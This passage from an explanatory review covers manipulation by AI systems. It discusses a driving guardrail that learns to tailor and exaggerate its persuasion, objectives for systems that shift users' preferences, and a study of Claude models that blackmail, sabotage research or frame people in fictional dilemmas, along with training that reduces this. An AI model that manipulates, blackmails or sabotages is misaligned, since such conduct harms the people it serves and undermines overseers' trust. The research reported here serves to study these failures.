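In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver, played by a larger Llama model. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if convinced that it was urgent. The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to word the advice so that the driver would act on it. It gave advice only when its monitor flagged what the driver was about to do.

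| Simulated driver | Safe arrivals, alone → with guardrail | Failed runs, alone → with guardrail | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Needs convincing | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped both drivers, but the one who needed convincing still failed in more than half of the runs. The guardrail also worded its advice differently for each driver. In one example, it advised the ordinary driver to steer left to get closer to the goal. For the other driver, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals.

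So a method for keeping people safe had produced a model that adapts its persuasion to its listener. Training scored the results by how far the car stayed from obstacles and the edge of the road, and did not penalize exaggeration. In this test the danger was real and the advice was correct. But if a false alarm had kept the car further from the obstacles, the same training would have rewarded it. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to count misleading the driver as a failure too, and find a way to measure it.

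Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that better models of these feedback loops could help someone build a system that manipulates its users. They thought the worst-case approach offered some protection because it treats all plausible reactions alike, without predicting which one a given message will produce. ReGuard lacks that protection, since it learned from the reactions of particular simulated drivers.

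### Putting the person in control

Amo Alonso and Pavone turn the roles round. In their account of a conversation, the controller is the user, or another AI agent, and the model is the system under control. They add the controller to their equations for the conversation:

c<sub>n+1</sub> = ψ(c<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n</sub>, ι<sub>n</sub>) and ζ<sub>n</sub> = Γ(a<sub>n</sub>).

Here c is the context and a is the model's output, as before. The new term ι is whatever the controller contributes, such as a prompt or an example, and ζ is the feature of the output that the controller cares about, such as how formal it is. The controller can't see or change anything else.

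The danger here is that the model won't produce the output a person wants. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a test for this that samples many conversations and records which outputs they reach. Suppose there are ten levels of formality, and a tester wants to be 95% sure of finding every level that at least a tenth of conversations would reach. The chance that J conversations all miss one such level is at most 0.9<sup>J</sup>, so 51 conversations are enough to bring the risk of missing any of the ten below 5%. The test can still miss levels that conversations reach less often, so "unreachable" here means hard to reach with the kinds of message sampled.

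One published test of this kind used Gemma3-4B and a controller that gave it only turn-by-turn corrections. After five turns, the controller could reliably obtain levels of formality across barely half of the range.

This kind of control does not protect a person whose aims the system has changed. The test treats the controller's target as fixed, so it does not account for the conversation altering that target. If a chatbot's earlier answers have led Bob to want conspiracy theories, a perfectly controllable chatbot will supply them on request, and by this measure Bob is still fully in control.

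Amo Alonso and Pavone regard intervention in the conversation as the last line of defence, because the model has already finished its output by then. They also want controllers inside the model. One existing method estimates a feature such as toxicity from the model's internal activity and makes the smallest correction needed to bring that feature into a permitted range. This can limit what the model writes, but it doesn't determine how the text will affect a particular reader.

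### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

A safety filter needs a failure set. People can agree fairly easily that burns and bankruptcy belong in it, because almost nobody comes to want either. Changes in opinions and tastes are harder to classify, since the person before the change and the person after it may disagree about whether it was a failure. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, using their model of a person whose reward function can change.

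| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Pleasing the person now, or changing them so that they score later steps higher | Converts Bob once there is time to recover the early loss |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Whatever they approve of in retrospect | Can reward converting Bob in a single step |
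| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Serving their original wishes | Can lock those wishes in or make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Serving that imagined person | Gives no credit for helping them grow beyond it, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Pleasing them without altering how they develop | Often leaves little to do but nothing |
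| Myopic reward | The person at the present step only | The best immediate reaction | Permits clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer trusts | Serving that version | Somebody must choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Improvements on inaction that no version objects to | Often permits only inaction |

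Initial reward, which scores a system by the person's original preferences, can still give it an incentive to influence them, even though it seems safest because the system gains nothing from the approval of the person's later self. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to convert him back.

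Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could give him the encouragement he needs to become one, but once he does, he will hate it. If the assistant is scored by his original ambition, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he then rates every step at −10. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

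Designers can also combine these objectives, as the preference-shift penalty for recommender systems does. Combining them reduces each objective's faults, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each version of the user.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing among the versions. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every cognitive state θ,

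where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward as the person in state θ would score it, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In all seven of the other objectives, the best policy can leave some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed.

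Suppose a pupil rates language lessons at 2 and no lessons at 0. After growing fond of the language, the pupil would rate lessons at 5 and would still rate no lessons at 0. The pupil prefers lessons both before and after, so a tutor may give them even though they will change the pupil.

The rule forbids showing Bob conspiracy theories even once, however much the converted Bob would enjoy them, because each exposure scores 110 points lower than inaction by his original self's standards. This is the right result for Bob, but Diana's numbers are identical, so the rule also forbids the trainer from getting her to exercise.

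The veto belongs to every version of the person that the system could create under some policy, including versions that a well-behaved system would never create. If the tutor could also put the pupil off languages for good, the version of the pupil who hates lessons could veto the lessons. A very persuasive system can therefore face a stricter rule than a weak one, even if it never uses its persuasiveness. The rule also requires a definition of inaction, which is especially hard to give for a chatbot.

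Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. They doubt that any single objective will solve the problem, but they note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they hope AI assistants can too.

### Training a model not to manipulate

Another approach is to restrict the means a system may use to change people, but not the outcome. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may also appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses.

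Whether the emails about Ruth's boiler meet this standard depends on facts. They can warn her that old boilers often fail in the first cold week if that is true and relevant to hers, but they can't invent a Friday deadline. Nobody has to work out what Ruth would have done without the emails or which version of her should judge them. Some cases are still hard, since a true warning aimed at her dread of a cold house could count as relevant information or as pressure on a weak spot.

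Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging each of them towards its own views could make opinions across society more alike, even if every conversation were honest. Claude may still disagree with people, and may write a persuasive essay on request, since both Claude and the person asking then know that the essay doesn't state Claude's views.

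Writing down a standard doesn't give a model the disposition to follow it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training that disposition. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant's replies in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

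Equally good results came from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The method depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

The advice data also generalised better. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. This supports teaching models reasons, but the main tests covered only blackmail, sabotage and framing, and a model that learns to avoid these may still flatter a user or invent a deadline.

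The disposition also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lasted through later reinforcement learning. A reward that favours manipulation would be a harder test. When Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from gameable users, mixing in general safety data hardly reduced the harm in their therapy setting. Nobody has shown whether training on the reasons for good behaviour would hold up better under the same reward.

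A released model's good behaviour on a test can also fail to carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on invented dilemmas like those in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has a week to get a reply from Ruth. To test that, its developer would have to run the week of emails, give the agent a target it could meet more easily by pressuring her, and check each claim it made to her.
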